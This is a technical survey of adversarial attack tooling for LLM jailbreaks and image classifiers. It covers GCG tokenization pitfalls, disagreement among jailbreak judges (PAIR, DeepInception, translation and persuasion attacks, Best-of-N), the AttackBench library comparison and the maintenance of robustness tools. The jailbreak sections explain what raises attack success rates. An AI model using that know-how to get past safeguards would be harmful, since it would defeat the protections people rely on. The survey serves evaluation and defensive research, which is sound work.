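GCG searches over lists of tokens, but a hosted model accepts only text and converts it to tokens itself. This conversion can undo the attack by giving the model different tokens from the ones GCG tested. For example, if GCG's output contains the neighbouring tokens "note" and "book", they become "notebook" when written as text, which the tokenizer may read as a single token.

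GCG tools try to discard candidates that cannot be entered as text by converting each one to text and back to tokens. Beyer and colleagues found that earlier tools checked only the text added by the attack, so they missed tokens that merged where this text met the rest of the prompt. Their library, AdversariaLLM, checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, it rejected 56.4% of the candidates, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG, another implementation. The difference is small on average, but it affected 94% of the runs. In some runs, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check could not be entered as text.

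Chat models also take their input in a template that marks who is speaking and where each turn ends. Templates differ between models, and a tester who uses the wrong one measures the model's behavior in a format it wasn't trained on. Some templates insert the current date, so the same test can send different input on different days.

After correcting these tokenizer and formatting errors, Beyer and colleagues got success rates up to 28% higher on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm.

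The replies can also depend on the software. Hugging Face's Transformers library can process several prompts of different lengths in one batch. Beyer and colleagues compared replies generated this way with replies generated one prompt at a time. They had each model always choose the most likely next token, so the replies should have been nearly identical. Across six models, the replies matched for only the first 22 tokens on average. The researchers' replacement code raised this to about 55, though it did slightly worse than the original on Phi-3-mini.

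A hosted service applies its own template and tokenizer, so the tester avoids many of these mistakes. But the tester can't see the template or tokenizer, so they can't check what the model received.

### Inference servers and versions of Transformers

A tester who has a model's weights may still lack gradients, because many people run open-weight models on inference software such as llama.cpp, which is built to produce text quickly and doesn't provide input gradients. Garak can test these models through its llama.cpp module, which needs only the paths to the program and the model file. LLMart needs a PyTorch version of the same model. Files for llama.cpp often store quantised weights, so, as with REOM, the tester should try any attack that succeeds on the PyTorch version on the version people use.

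Attack code can also depend on a particular version of Transformers. To save time, a GCG program can store the model's intermediate results for the part of the prompt that doesn't change. Older versions of Transformers kept these results in nested tuples of tensors, and newer ones use cache objects. Code written for the tuples may fail after an upgrade, but testers often need the upgrade to run a new model architecture that older versions don't include. They then have to repair the attack, even though the attack and the model both use PyTorch.

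An attack that works on one language model may not run on another. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks against 25 models for *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, but couldn't complete every run, partly because of problems with particular models, tokenizers and attack implementations.

### Hosted models that change

With garak or PyRIT, a tester can send the same prompts to models from several companies without knowing which frameworks the models use. But the results may not hold later because, as Derczynski and colleagues note, providers sometimes change a model from one day to the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out hosted models partly for this reason. It also reports that providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests for judging.

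Suppose 10 of 50 prompts succeed in March and 5 in June. The provider may have retrained the model, added a filter or changed the template. The difference could also be due to chance, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, cites this randomness as a reason to test at scale, so that a red team can estimate how often a failure occurs.

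Repetition also changes the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. A success rate that counts a request as broken after any successful reply therefore means little without the number of attempts, K.

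Garak and PyRIT both save prompts and replies, so a tester can score replies from March and June with the same judge, even if the March model is no longer available. If the scores still differ, a change in the judge didn't cause the difference.

A model's relative score in garak can change even when the model doesn't. According to its *Calibration* page, garak compares each model's pass rate with the average for a group of reference models and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If the group averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that passes 80% of the time scores +1, "much better than average". If a newer group averages 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same model scores −1. Garak's developers therefore have to choose between keeping the group current and keeping old scores comparable.

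### Automated judges

An attack on an image classifier has succeeded if the label is wrong, but checking an attack on a language model requires judging whether the reply complied with the request. Tests with thousands of replies usually use software to make that judgment.

PyRIT treats a judge as new whenever its model, instructions or temperature (which controls how random its answers are) changes, and can store accuracy figures for each version. In PyRIT's *Scorer Metrics*, the most accurate configuration agreed with human labels 83% of the time, but it was wrong about a quarter or so of the replies it counted as successful attacks. Two other configurations used GPT-4o at the same temperature but scored 81% and 74%, presumably because their instructions differed. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes similar tests for garak's detectors, but its developers haven't tested every detector.

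Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the replies in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A classifier trained on human preferences gives the reply a risk score, and anything above 0.5 is a success.
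- A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, each from 1 to 5.

The third judge gives every refusal a score of 0. For other replies, it adds the two ratings, subtracts 2 and divides by 8. A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so ratings of 4 and 3 pass with 0.625, but two ratings of 3 fail with 0.5.

These are the average success rates over the three models for five of the attacks:

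| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated revision (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Gradient search (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation scored highest of the eight attacks under the first two judges and lowest under the third. The researchers read the 50 translation replies from Vicuna that the classifier's selection step had picked. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success.

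The language-model judge wasn't always the strictest. It counted all 50 persuasion attacks on Vicuna as successes, while keyword matching counted 46. Keyword matching may have missed replies that included a refusal phrase but still complied, or the language-model judge may have been wrong. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual replies, so their results can't establish which judge is most accurate.

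The attack settings also affected the results. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 replies and DeepInception only one. When both were limited to five replies, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. For that second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on replies may not explain all of the reversal.

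They then asked Llama 2 each request 100 times without any attack. The model had refused all 50 unaltered requests in the main test, but with 100 tries it produced at least one apparent success for every request according to keyword matching, and for half of them according to the language-model judge. Some of these replies were incoherent or off topic.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supplies the human labels that Nguyen and colleagues lacked. People agreed with an automated judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies it had marked as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

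This test was harder than those most judges face because it excluded the obvious refusals that the first judge had already recognised. That probably explains much of the gap between these results and PyRIT's 83%. But the hard cases decide an attack's success rate. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one if an attack generates 100 of them for one request. Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate in one of the paper's comparisons but the lowest after the researchers corrected for such errors.

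Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because for some kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still often wrong. A tester therefore needs people to label a sample of replies from the same model and attack, using a written definition of success. The definition matters because papers define success differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a reply as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Nguyen and colleagues' third judge also requires the reply to be specific and convincing.

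## AttackBench: the same attack in six libraries

An image classifier's measured robustness depends on whose attack code the tester runs, even though each label is either right or wrong, unlike the debatable question of whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request. For AttackBench, a benchmark that scores attacks instead of models, Cinà and colleagues ran the same attacks from six libraries on the same classifiers. Some pairs of versions of the same attack differed by more than 60 points out of 100.

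### DEEPSEC's rewritten attacks

In 2019, five years before AttackBench, Xiang Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a platform that put 16 attacks and 13 defences behind one interface. They rewrote the attacks and defences to fit it. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, checked four of the attacks and one of the defences and found at least one significant flaw in each.

The rewritten attacks were too weak. These are their success rates on MNIST digits:

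| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's version, same model) |
| Jacobian saliency map attack | 76% | 95% (CleverHans) |
| Basic iterative method | 75.6% | 100% (earlier published result) |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% (earlier published result) |

The last two comparisons involve different models, so they are weaker evidence than the first. Over 16 runs of DEEPSEC's FGSM, Carlini got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so many of the differences between attacks in DEEPSEC's tables could be due to chance.

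DEEPSEC's experiments also mislabelled a transfer attack as white-box. Ling and colleagues made adversarial examples on an undefended model, kept the ones that fooled it, and tried those on the defended models. This method distorted the rankings too. Against one defence, a single-step attack succeeded 39% of the time and its iterative version only 16.3%. But the single-step rate came from 134 images and the iterative rate from 1,000, so the single-step attack fooled the defended model on about 52 images and the iterative one on 163.

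Carlini advised comparing any rewritten attack with an existing version. CleverHans already had correct versions of the attacks in question, but Ling and colleagues hadn't checked theirs against them.

### How AttackBench runs an attack

Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from the original researchers' code and from Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and Adversarial Library (AdvLib). They counted versions for different norms separately: 6 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞.

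AttackBench tested attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, most of them from RobustBench. Each group included one undefended model. The researchers chose one of the CIFAR-10 models because its defence masks its gradients. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a random 5,000 from ImageNet.

Each attack can make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which make predictions, and backward passes, which compute gradients. An ordinary PGD attack uses one of each per step, so it can take 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't improve its result.

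The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example from the whole run. Some libraries return the last one instead, even if an earlier one was closer to the original image. A tester who calls such a library directly may therefore get worse results than AttackBench reports.

The researchers kept each attack's default settings, with a few exceptions. They shortened most versions of the Carlini & Wagner attack, whose usual 10,000 steps would have exceeded the limit. To find the smallest successful change with fixed-budget attacks, they ran each one at ten values of ε, doubling ε until the attack succeeded (or halving it until the attack failed) and then narrowing the range.

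Suppose an ℓ∞ attack can fool a model on one image with any ε above 5.2/255. In units of 1/255, the search tries 1, 2 and 4, which fail, and then 8, which succeeds. It then tries 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.125 and 5.1875, and returns 5.25, the smallest value that succeeded. That makes ten trials, so with 2,000 passes in total, each trial gets about 200.

### The optimality score

A robustness curve shows how a model's accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. The better the attack, the faster the curve falls and the smaller the area under it. AttackBench turns this area into a score called local optimality:

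optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and A is the area under the attack's curve between budgets of 0 and ε₀. A* is the same area for a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. ε₀ is the budget at which this best attack reduces accuracy to zero.

For example, suppose a model classifies four of five images correctly, and two attacks find these smallest changes, in units of 1/255:

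| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | none found | 4 |
| 5 (already misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best attack reduces accuracy to zero at ε₀ = 4, so ρε₀ is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Under attack 1, accuracy is 80% up to a budget of 1, 60% up to 2 and 40% up to 4, so the area is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.2. The area is 2.6 for attack 2 and 2.0 for the best attack. Attack 1 therefore scores (3.2 − 2.2)/(3.2 − 2.0), or 83%, and attack 2 scores 50%. The two attacks would look equal in a test at ε = 4/255 alone, because each leaves the model with 20% accuracy.

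The published formula uses ρ(ε₀), the accuracy at ε₀, instead of the clean accuracy ρ. This must be a misprint, because accuracy under the best attack is zero at ε₀ by definition, and the formula as printed would give weaker attacks higher scores.

AttackBench ranks attacks by global optimality, which is an attack's average score over all the models for a dataset. A score of 100% would mean that no other attack in the benchmark found a smaller change for any image. A smaller change could still exist, and adding a better attack later would lower the other attacks' scores.

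### The best and worst scores

These are the highest and lowest global scores for each norm:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet | Worst on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, original: 98.4% | σ-zero, original: 99.8% | not listed |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, AdvLib: 93.2% | APGD, original: 98.0% | BB, Foolbox: about 24% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, AdvLib and Foolbox: 92.9% | DDN, AdvLib and Foolbox: 98.6% | BIM, ART: 22.6% |
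| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, original and AdvLib: 97.6% | Targeted APGD, AdvLib: 99.2% | BB, Foolbox: 32.0% |

BIM is the basic iterative method, and BB is the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the model already gets wrong. APGD is AutoAttack's form of PGD. The targeted version of APGD tries several wrong labels and keeps the best result. The 38% that Cinà and colleagues print for BB under ℓ1 is its success rate, and its optimality scores on the five models average 24%.

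On the undefended model, Foolbox's ℓ1 version of BB made more than 600 predictions per image and computed no gradients. It apparently never found a starting image, much like HopSkipJump in Azure's satellite-photo example.

Several of the best attacks, including σ-zero and DDN, come from members of the AttackBench team, and so does AdvLib. That is a reason for some caution, but AdvLib didn't win every comparison. Averaging the scores for the five CIFAR-10 models gives these results for different versions of the same attack:

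| Attack | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 62.9% (five libraries) | 62.9% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 93.2% (AdvLib) | 88.2% (ART) |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 83.0% (Torchattacks) | 54.7% (AdvLib) |
| FMN, ℓ2 | 90.8% (AdvLib) | 53.9% (Foolbox) |
| BIM, ℓ2 | 88.3% (Foolbox) | 22.6% (ART) |

AdvLib has the best PGD under ℓ∞ but the worst under ℓ2, where ART's version scores 82.4%. Foolbox's version of FMN, a minimum-norm attack, matches the original almost exactly under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ but performs much worse than the original under ℓ2. A tester therefore can't choose one library as the most reliable for every attack and norm.

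FGSM is the exception, with identical scores from all five libraries on every model. It takes a single step, which leaves developers few settings to choose differently. ART runs that step in NumPy, Foolbox uses EagerPy and CleverHans calls PyTorch directly, so these three ways of getting a model's gradients don't have to change the result.

Choosing the wrong attack can hurt an evaluation more than choosing the wrong library. On the model with masked gradients, the original code for APGD scored 92.8%, while none of the three ℓ2 versions of DeepFool scored above 1.2%. The original code for FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, scored 1.4% on that model and 96.8% on the undefended one.

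### Why ART's APGD scored 26%

Cinà and colleagues focus most on the gap between two implementations of APGD under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10. The original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. They inspected the code and traced the gap to the number of random starting points, which defaults to one in the original and five in ART.

Extra starting points normally make an attack stronger because the tester keeps the best result, but in AttackBench they share 2,000 passes. If one start at one value of ε takes 200 passes, five starts take 1,000, and the search can try only two values of ε instead of ten. Under ℓ1 the search begins at ε = 10, and the attack may succeed there but run out of passes before trying smaller values.

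But the restarts probably aren't the whole explanation, because ART uses the same default under every norm:

| Norm | Original APGD | ART's APGD |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 90.9% | 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | 92.9% | 71.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 97.5% | 77.5% |

ART's version loses about 20 points under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but 65 under ℓ1. On the undefended model, it scored 95.8% under ℓ2 but only 12% under ℓ1. It used an average of 1,176 passes per image in the ℓ1 tests, so on many images it must have stopped before reaching the limit.

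The two ℓ1 versions may be different algorithms. The original is APGD-ℓ1, which Croce and Hein designed in 2021 because the usual ℓ1 step works badly on images. That step puts the whole change into the pixel value with the largest gradient. If the value is already 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1, and the rest of the step is wasted. APGD-ℓ1 spreads the remainder over the next most influential values. The results list ART's version as plain APGD, which suggests it lacks this improvement.

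A tester can separate the two explanations by setting ART's `nb_random_init` to 1 and running the attack again. In an ordinary test at one fixed ε, with no limit on passes, the five starts would make the attack slower but no weaker, and may even make it stronger. *Less is more*, a study of AutoAttack's components, found that the benefit of random starting points may depend on the model's architecture.

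*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short follow-up by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), credits the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the scores for individual models put AdvLib's version at about 81%. The paper advises testers to audit an attack's code before relying on it, since small differences can greatly change how robust a model appears.

### A different loss on ImageNet

The original code did badly in another comparison, on ImageNet, where its APGD scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's scored 95.9% and 97.0%. On CIFAR-10, the two versions were within about two points of each other.

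Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original uses the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, this ratio is

(correct logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

and the attack tries to lower it. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 6 and 2, the ratio is 4/8 = 0.5. A model that multiplies all its logits by ten still gives 0.5. The cross-entropy loss, however, falls from about 0.018 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero. The gradient almost disappears with it, and the attack has little to follow.

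This is a plausible cause, but the evidence is mixed. The original code's ℓ1 attack scored 98.0% on the same ImageNet models, so the problem didn't affect every norm. The published ranking also lists the original and AdvLib versions as performing about equally under ℓ2, which contradicts the 36.2%. A tester who wants to use the original code on ImageNet should try both losses.

### Crashes and an attack that never ran

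Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. Four of them cause crashes:

- The original BB code crashes unless it finds a misclassified starting point for every image.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if any label equals the number of classes.
- Torchattacks' FAB crashes under ℓ1 because part of its code covers only ℓ2 and ℓ∞.
- Foolbox's FMN crashes under ℓ0 when it projects the image back into the allowed range.

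The fifth is a missing feature. ART's Jacobian saliency map attack has no untargeted version, so the researchers couldn't include it.

Another attack failed without an error message. On every CIFAR-10 model, Torchattacks' APGD made one prediction per image and computed no gradients. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, about the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack. The attack had done nothing, perhaps because its code didn't work with AttackBench's wrapper or batches. By the formula, its optimality score should have been zero, but the reported score is 66%. An attack's success rate and number of gradients can reveal this kind of failure, so they are worth checking before trusting its optimality score.

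Foolbox has had no recent release, so its FMN crash is probably still there. The scores for ART and Torchattacks are for the versions AttackBench tested, so anyone using a newer version should repeat the comparison.

### What a low score means

A low score can come from a bug, a default setting or inefficient code. For example, the original FAB and ART's Carlini & Wagner attack compute the gradient of the difference between two logits by computing each logit's gradient separately and subtracting, which takes two backward passes instead of one. The result is the same, so without a limit on passes the attack would only run for longer. AttackBench allows 2,000 passes, so the attack completes fewer steps before it reaches the limit.

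Speed also depends on the library. Of the six, only AdvLib lets the tester set a different ε for each image in a batch, which makes the search for each image's smallest change much faster. On one CIFAR-10 model, Foolbox's PGD took more than five times as long as AdvLib's with the same number of passes.

All nine targets are PyTorch image classifiers, so AttackBench doesn't measure differences between frameworks. It can't show whether Foolbox's PGD is as strong on a JAX model as on a PyTorch one, or whether CleverHans's separate TensorFlow code matches its PyTorch code. It also leaves out targeted and black-box attacks. *TransferBench* tests some of what AttackBench omits, and found earlier tests of transfer attacks too optimistic, partly because they had left out robust target models.

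The number of experiments is also unclear. Cinà and colleagues report 815, and the AttackBench website repeats the figure. But 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models make 510 experiments, and 35 on four ImageNet models make 140, for a total of 650. The other 165 are unexplained. The scores don't depend on the total.

### One interface, different defaults

Some of the same researchers later turned the benchmark into a package, which *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, describes as a more modular version. It gives every attack the same interface, so users can switch from one library's PGD to another's by changing only the name. The model must be a PyTorch module that takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and returns logits, and the attack must return images in the same range. These rules prevent the mistakes with pixel ranges and probabilities that are easy to make with ART.

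The rules don't cover the loss, the step size or the number of restarts. By default, for example, Torchattacks' APGD takes 10 steps from one starting point with the cross-entropy loss, while ART's uses five starting points and AdvLib's uses the DLR loss. A tester can run all three through one interface and still get results that aren't comparable. Besides the attack's name and ε, a report should therefore give the library, its version, the loss, and the number of steps and restarts.

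## Twenty-eight robustness tools in January 2026: coverage and maintenance

Most of the libraries in which Cinà and colleagues found bugs and weak defaults no longer have anyone regularly working on them to fix these problems. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 open-source tools and found that developers had changed the main code of only five in the previous six months.

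### How the researchers chose the tools

The researchers started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. They drew up 43 search terms from those tools' documentation and code, such as "adversarial robustness" and "import art", and used them to search GitHub. For each term, they kept up to ten projects with the most stars (bookmarks from users) and up to ten results from a code search. This gave 334 new candidates. They rejected 317, including coursework, scripts for reproducing a single paper and projects without an approved open-source licence. The remaining 17 brought the total to 28.

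The search covered only Python projects and used search terms drawn from established libraries. Neither garak nor PyRIT is among the 28, probably because their developers write more about vulnerabilities and risks than about robustness. Adversarial Library, the source of several of the best attacks in AttackBench, is also missing.

### Tasks and attack types

Owotogbe and colleagues put each tool in one category, according to the kind of model it tests:

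| Kind of model | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 13 | 46.4% |
| Traditional machine learning | 5 | 17.9% |
| Natural-language processing | 4 | 14.3% |
| Large language models | 3 | 10.7% |
| Federated learning (many devices train one model) | 1 | 3.6% |
| Graph learning (models of networks) | 1 | 3.6% |
| Vision-language models | 1 | 3.6% |

The complaint that attack libraries cover only a few tasks is fair for most of these tools individually, but less so for the group. A quarter of them test some type of language model, and the share would be higher if the list included garak and PyRIT. But the list has only one specialised tool for graph models and one for vision-language models.

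The categories also hide some of the tools' variety. ART counts once, although its attacks go well beyond image classifiers. "Deep learning" isn't a task, so the 46.4% doesn't show how many tools work only on image classifiers.

Types of attack are less varied, with evasion attacks making up 89.1% of the attacks in the 28 tools. The rest include poisoning, model extraction and backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. The tools' attack counts add up to 585, so about 64 are of types other than evasion. This total counts a method once for each tool that includes it. Counterfit's 82 attacks include many from ART and TextAttack, for example, so evasion's share of distinct methods could be quite different.

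The high share of evasion attacks is a drawback for a company worried about tampered training data, but not for someone who wants adversarial examples. The study doesn't separate white-box from black-box attacks, so it can't address the other half of the complaint.

### Five active tools

The researchers classified each tool as of 21 January 2026. They called a tool active if its main branch (the principal copy of its code) had at least one commit (a saved change) in the previous 180 days, or since 25 July 2025. They called it archived if its owner had made it read-only, and inactive otherwise.

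Five tools were active: ART, SecML-Torch, LLMart, SecML-Malware, which attacks detectors of malicious Windows programs, and ASTRA-RL, which uses reinforcement learning to find prompts that make language models misbehave. Microsoft had archived PromptBench, its library for testing language models. The other 22 were inactive. These are the figures for the tools that earlier sections describe:

| Tool | Stars | Contributors | First and last commit | Status |
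|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 5,784 | 109 | 2017, 2025 | Active |
| SecML-Torch | 102 | 10 | 2023, 2025 | Active |
| LLMart | 44 | 4 | 2024, 2025 | Active |
| TextAttack | 3,348 | 56 | 2019, 2025 | Inactive |
| Counterfit | 904 | 7 | 2021, 2025 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2,936 | 32 | 2017, 2024 | Inactive |
| CleverHans | 6,402 | 108 | 2016, 2023 | Inactive |
| Torchattacks | 2,135 | 16 | 2019, 2023 | Inactive |
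| AutoAttack | 733 | 15 | 2020, 2023 | Inactive |
| AdverTorch | 1,363 | 16 | 2018, 2022 | Inactive |
| OpenAttack | 764 | 12 | 2020, 2022 | Inactive |
| DEEPSEC | 226 | 1 | 2019, 2019 | Inactive |

Star counts are a poor guide to whether a tool is maintained. CleverHans has the most stars of all 28 tools, but its last commit was in 2023, while LLMart, with 44 stars, was active. Project descriptions can also be out of date. The CleverHans README, which SourceForge (2024) reproduces, still describes the library as "under continual development".

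The number of active tools depends partly on the cut-off. Counting every tool with a commit in 2025 as active would raise the number from five to 11, because six of the inactive tools, including TextAttack and Counterfit, had commits in the first seven months of that year. However, 12 of the 22 inactive tools had no commits after 2023, so they would still count as inactive with a moderately longer window.

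Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that work on research tools often slows once the related paper is finished or funding ends. ART has had more lasting support. IBM gave it to LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation organisation, in 2020. Even so, its developers took an average of 173 days to close an issue, compared with 149 days for Foolbox and 80 for CleverHans, both of which are inactive.

### The cost of supporting several frameworks

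An attack library may need repairs when a framework it supports changes, for example when PyTorch's developers remove a function. A PyTorch-only library has to follow one set of releases, and a library that also supports TensorFlow and JAX has to follow three. ART has to follow eight, although one repair to a wrapper can fix many of its attacks.

Testing also gets harder. Foolbox's tests specify JAX 0.2.17, TensorFlow 2.6.4 and PyTorch 1.10.1, according to ecosyste.ms. Attacks that pass with those old versions may still fail with current ones. A developer who updates one framework may have to update the others, because all three must work with the same version of NumPy if they share an environment.

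To see what maintenance involves, Owotogbe and colleagues searched the tools' issues and pull requests (proposed changes) for words related to software upkeep. They checked a sample of 120 matches by hand and judged 118 relevant. Four of the searches gave these results:

| Search term | Matches | Median days to close | Mean days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changelog | 530 | 1.45 | 24.89 |
| API (a program's interface to other code) | 320 | 4.87 | 54.41 |
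| Deprecation (plans to remove a function) | 104 | 2.43 | 22.12 |
| Backward compatibility | 16 | 32.75 | 50.56 |

Developers usually closed deprecation records within a few days. Records about backward compatibility (keeping users' old code working after a change) typically took about a month to close, though that figure comes from only 15 closed records. For interface changes, the mean is 11 times the median because a few records stayed open for a very long time. These times don't measure effort, since a five-minute fix can wait months for review.

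Many of the changelog matches probably came from bots. When a new version of a package appears, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, opens a pull request and copies the package's changelog into the description. In the year to mid-2025, bots opened 101 of ART's 135 pull requests, according to ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats*. These updates are maintenance, but many need little human work.

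The records show that compatibility work is common, but it's unclear how much of it each extra framework causes, because the searches also matched changes to other packages and to the tools' own interfaces. ART's developers have reduced their compatibility work by dropping support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet.

Owotogbe and colleagues didn't classify the tools by number of supported frameworks, so they didn't test whether libraries that support several become inactive sooner. They also considered many of their other categories too small for reliable comparisons. The individual tools provide mixed evidence. ART supports many frameworks and was active, but so were SecML-Torch and LLMart, which support only PyTorch. Foolbox and CleverHans support three frameworks and were inactive, as were the PyTorch libraries AdverTorch and Torchattacks.

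### How long tools stay active

The researchers also estimated how long a tool stays active after its first commit. They used the Kaplan-Meier method, which can include tools that are still active and so have no known final lifespan.

Suppose three tools became inactive after one, three and four years, and a fourth is two years old and still active. After one year, three of the four tools are active, so the estimated share still active is 75%. The fourth tool leaves the calculation at two years without counting as a failure. At three years, one of the two remaining tools becomes inactive, so the estimate falls by half to 37.5%. The median is the age at which the estimate first reaches 50% or less, which here is three years. If the fourth tool had counted as a failure at two years, the median would have been two years.

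The study applied this method to 27 tools, leaving out PromptBench. It dated each tool's inactivity from 180 days after its last commit. The paper gives two sets of results and calls the first its primary analysis:

| | Primary analysis | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to inactivity | 3.39 years | 2.89 years |
| Still active after one year | 92.44% | 85.7% |
| Still active after three years | Not given | 46.8% |
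| Still active after five years | 30.42% | 25.5% |

Owotogbe and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two medians are almost exactly 180 days apart, so the second set probably counts the time to the last commit, without the 180-day wait. The second set may also include PromptBench, since 85.7% is 24 out of 28. The first set is the better one to use because it matches the method the paper describes.

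Estimates beyond five years are much less certain because few of the tools are old enough to provide evidence.

### Using an inactive tool

An inactive tool can still work. The formula for FGSM hasn't changed since 2014, and a correct implementation may need no new commits until the framework it depends on changes. A lack of changes can even be useful for a benchmark. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare models from different years, and a stronger version of AutoAttack would make old and new results harder to compare.

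Many people use old versions of software even when newer ones are available. Over three months in 2026, about 37% of ART downloads were for versions other than the latest, according to pepy.tech, though this includes automated installations.

Problems are more likely when the model is new and needs a recent version of its framework. A tester should first try the attack on a model with a known result, using the same framework version. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the tool's exact version or commit, the framework version and the settings, and keeping a copy of the whole software environment. Someone can then repeat the test even if the tool's developers never update it.

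### Releases since January 2026

Of the four libraries below, only SecML-Torch had a new release in the months after the study's reference date:

| Library | Latest version | Last checked | New release in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecML-Torch | 1.4 | April 2026 | Yes |
| ART | 1.20.1 (July 2025) | June 2026 | No |
| Foolbox | 3.3.4 (more than two years old) | June 2026 | No |
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 (July 2021) | Spring 2026 | No |

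PyPI's *SecML-Torch Library* page listed version 1.3 in February, and PyPI had version 1.4 by late April. CleverHans's latest release is about two years older than its last commit, so someone who installs the released package misses any later fixes. Depscope, a site that rates software packages, gives CleverHans 0 out of 25 for maintenance but labels it "safe to use".

ART was active in January even though its latest release was more than six months old, because the study counted commits, not releases. It may have become inactive since. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page dates its last push (an upload of changes to any branch) to 12 December 2025. OpenTrain, which checks whether research code is ready to run, found on 9 June 2026 that the last update was 180 days old. Without another commit that week, ART would have become inactive under the study's rule.

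The Linux Foundation's LFX Insights page labels ART "Active" but rates its health "Fair", at 43 out of 65, partly because development is slow. Three active maintainers can approve changes, and the median response time is 30 days.

This slow pace can delay fixes for security flaws. NIST's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) describes a second flaw in ART's Kubeflow component, which can let an attacker run code through a test's settings and affects every version up to 1.20.1. For the first flaw, which involves model files, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) page still listed no fixed version in July 2026, two months after the flaw became public.
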